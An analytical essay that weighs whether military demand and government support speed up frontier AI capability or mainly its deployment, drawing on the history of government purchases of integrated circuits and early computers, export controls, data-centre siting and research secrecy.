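Government demand once sped up computing itself. In 1958, without government funding, Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first integrated circuit, which combines many electronic components on one chip. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) reports that the armed services were paying for several other ways to shrink electronics at the time, and that his invention did not fit into any of those programmes.

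Private buyers were sceptical. IBM, the chipmakers' largest private customer, decided not to use integrated circuits in its new 360 series of computers. The government took the risk instead. In 1962 NASA chose them for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile's guidance system. Slomovic's figures show that for the first two years the government bought almost every integrated circuit that American companies shipped.

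| Year | Total shipments | Government purchases | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

The government kept buying more, but civilian sales grew faster, and the government's share fell to 10% by 1978, according to Mowery's *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (2011). These shares are approximate; for 1965, Slomovic gives 72%, while one of Mowery's tables gives 55%. They also include purchases by civilian agencies such as NASA, whose Apollo computer was the largest user of integrated circuits through 1965, according to the Computer History Museum. The early history is therefore evidence about government demand, only part of which was military.

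The purchases helped mainly by making chips cheaper. Each time manufacturers doubled the total number of chips they had ever made, the cost of making one fell by 20–30%. Suppose a chip costs $100 to make, and government orders raise that total eightfold, which is three doublings. The cost then falls to between $34 and $51, and customers who would never have paid $100 can afford the chip.

Large military orders also encouraged companies to invest and helped spread what they learned. Mowery compares the prospect of such an order to a prize, which led Texas Instruments to spend its own money on a chip the military would want. The armed forces also required each supplier to arrange a second manufacturer for the same chip, so companies had to share designs and production methods with competitors.

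Military money was even more important for early computers. The Army paid for ENIAC, generally considered the first fully electronic digital computer in the United States. From 1949 to 1959, the federal government paid for 59% of computer research and development at seven large companies, including IBM and General Electric. When IBM was deciding whether to fully develop its 650 computer, it expected to sell 250, including 50 to the government, but it eventually sold 1,800. By 1966 the government had at most 10% of the computers installed in the country.

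Nobody knows how much later chips and computers would have developed without this support. Slomovic considers the view that the government brought the microelectronics industry forward by a few years at most, since telephone companies and computer makers would eventually have needed its products. If government demand could bring AI forward by a few years too, that would matter a great deal to forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within a decade.

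But frontier AI already has plenty of other buyers. The government supported integrated circuits when private customers doubted them, whereas the Pentagon buys models that companies already sell to civilians. To match the government's 37% share of the chip market in 1968, the Pentagon would have to provide about $268 billion of the four firms' $725 billion in capital investment. That is more than its whole regular procurement request for 2027, just under $260 billion. Capital investment is not the same as sales, but the comparison shows that the Pentagon is far from being AI's main customer.

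The Pentagon's later experience with chips is a better guide. By the 1970s military chips often lagged behind civilian ones, so the Pentagon began a programme to develop very fast chips for its own weapons. It planned to spend about $200 million over six years, but the programme took ten years and cost nearly $900 million. Mowery concludes that the programme failed to meet its objectives, although Slomovic, writing before it ended, reported that it had met its first technical goals. By then commercial customers dominated the chip market, and the Pentagon had little influence over how the technology developed.

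Lackey writes that private investors have put a great deal of money into defence technology companies because they expect government contracts, even though these companies receive less than 1% of the Pentagon's contract spending. This investment may make the companies' products much better, but a company that builds planning software on top of somebody else's language model does not improve the model.

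### Land, power, chips and political protection

A government can also help AI companies without buying anything from them. It could let them build data centres on military land, speed up permits and connections to the power grid, restrict chip exports to China, or protect the companies from regulation.

Land and faster permits add computing power only if a data centre opens sooner than it otherwise would have. Suppose a company would have to wait until 2030 for enough electricity at a civilian site, but could open on a military base in 2028. The base gives it two extra years of computing. If the civilian site could also have opened in 2028, the base adds nothing. Counting sites or permits can't distinguish these cases, so showing that a base added computing power would require knowing what was delaying each project.

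Export controls have a less direct effect. When chip factories are at full capacity, a chip that China can't buy is available to an American lab, but the total number of chips stays the same. The controls mainly hold China back. They can also hurt the labs they are supposed to help, as they did in June 2026, when Anthropic shut off access to its most advanced models.

Political protection of civilian labs may matter most. The AI Futures Project predicts a reluctance to restrain these labs, which could speed up capability growth even if the Pentagon buys nothing, because regulation would delay fewer training runs. But commercial interests also push for lighter regulation, so the effect of military rivalry is harder to isolate here.

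Whether avoiding a rule speeds up capability also depends on the rule. A longer government review before a model's release would delay its sale, but the developer could probably keep using the model for its own research during the review, so avoiding the review would speed up deployment more than capability. A limit on the size of training runs would affect capability directly. The strongest evidence that political protection speeds up capability would therefore be a government that wanted such a limit and dropped it for fear of a rival.

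There seems to be no clear evidence so far that any of these four kinds of help has added computing power. They may still have done so, particularly if officials sped up a power connection. But the four firms were planning to invest hundreds of billions of dollars for commercial reasons, so they would probably have built most of their data centres anyway.

### What a model can learn from military use

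In the 1960s the military gave chipmakers extensive feedback on how their products performed, which Slomovic describes as one way it helped them improve. Ukraine's drone companies learn from soldiers in much the same way. A frontier lab has less opportunity to learn this way because it may never see how the armed forces use its model. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it might have learned nothing from even a day of very heavy use on classified networks.

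Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes similar obstacles that they expect in civilian life. They argue that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so developers may have to learn from each organisation's use of AI separately. Privacy concerns and regulation can also stop organisations from sharing data. Armed forces are an extreme case, since sharing their data can reveal their methods to an enemy.

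Even if a lab could get combat data, the data would mostly improve narrow skills. Ukraine's labelled drone footage can teach a model to recognise a camouflaged tank, but there is little reason to expect it to improve the model's mathematics or programming. Even with drone footage, several small models worked better for Ukraine's developers than one large one.

General models still have weaknesses that military data might correct. In the Vals test, Claude Opus 5.5 often marked the Minab school as a military target, and more examples of walled-off civilian buildings might have prevented that mistake. Developers could also argue that every new kind of data helps a little because general ability comes from many narrow skills, but battlefield footage would then be one small source among many. There seems to be no public evidence that such footage has improved a frontier model's general abilities.

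Much military use of language models is office work, and a lab can learn how to improve its models at such work from its civilian customers, who are far more numerous and whose work is not secret.

### How secrecy and control could slow research

Military interest can also slow a technology down. When Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947, its managers worried that the armed forces would classify it and prevent civilian use. They told the military only a week before announcing it publicly in 1948, according to Slomovic. They could wait that long because Bell Labs had developed it without government money. In the end, the military did not ask for secrecy.

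Similar fears affected the Pentagon's later chip programme, which was meant to give the military the best chips. Its security rules could restrict exports, prevent companies from publishing their research, or cut off access to the technology completely. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices, two leading chip companies, stayed out and gave the risk of such restrictions as a reason.

The American military, however, often chose openness over secrecy in computing's early years. It helped pay to distribute the proceedings of a 1951 conference on transistors, and it let designs for early computers circulate widely among universities and companies. Mowery contrasts this with the greater secrecy of the British and Soviet militaries. American officials seem to have thought that they needed a large computer industry and could not build one in secret.

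Today's labs would lose a lot if the government made their research strictly secret. Each lab would have to rediscover more of what the others know. Security clearances also take time; Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months. If every researcher at a frontier lab needed a personal clearance, the lab would find it harder to hire people, especially foreign nationals.

Government control might instead speed up research by combining the labs' chips and researchers. A combined project could train a larger model than any one company, and its members would no longer duplicate each other's work. But it would lose the benefit of competitors trying different methods, which helped the early chip industry find out what worked.

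Money alone would not make such a project much larger than what companies already do. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of GDP in 1944. The same share of a roughly $30 trillion economy would be about $120 billion a year, a sixth of what the four firms planned to invest in 2026. A state could add more by taking control of private computing power than by matching that spending, but it would risk driving away the people who know how to use the computers.

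### Deployment survives better than capability

Military demand has brought commercial models onto classified networks and paid for AI on drones, so the claim that competition speeds up deployment is well supported. There is much weaker support for the claim that it speeds up frontier capability, because the contracts are too small, the largest budget request depends on Congress, and the labs can learn little from secret use.

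Fear of a rival could still speed up capability by making governments unwilling to restrain the labs. This could happen even if the military bought nothing, because it depends on what politicians believe the armed forces will need. It would also be hard to detect until a government seriously considered limiting the training of more powerful models. If the government then rejected the limit mainly because China might not accept one, military competition would have affected capability as well as deployment.
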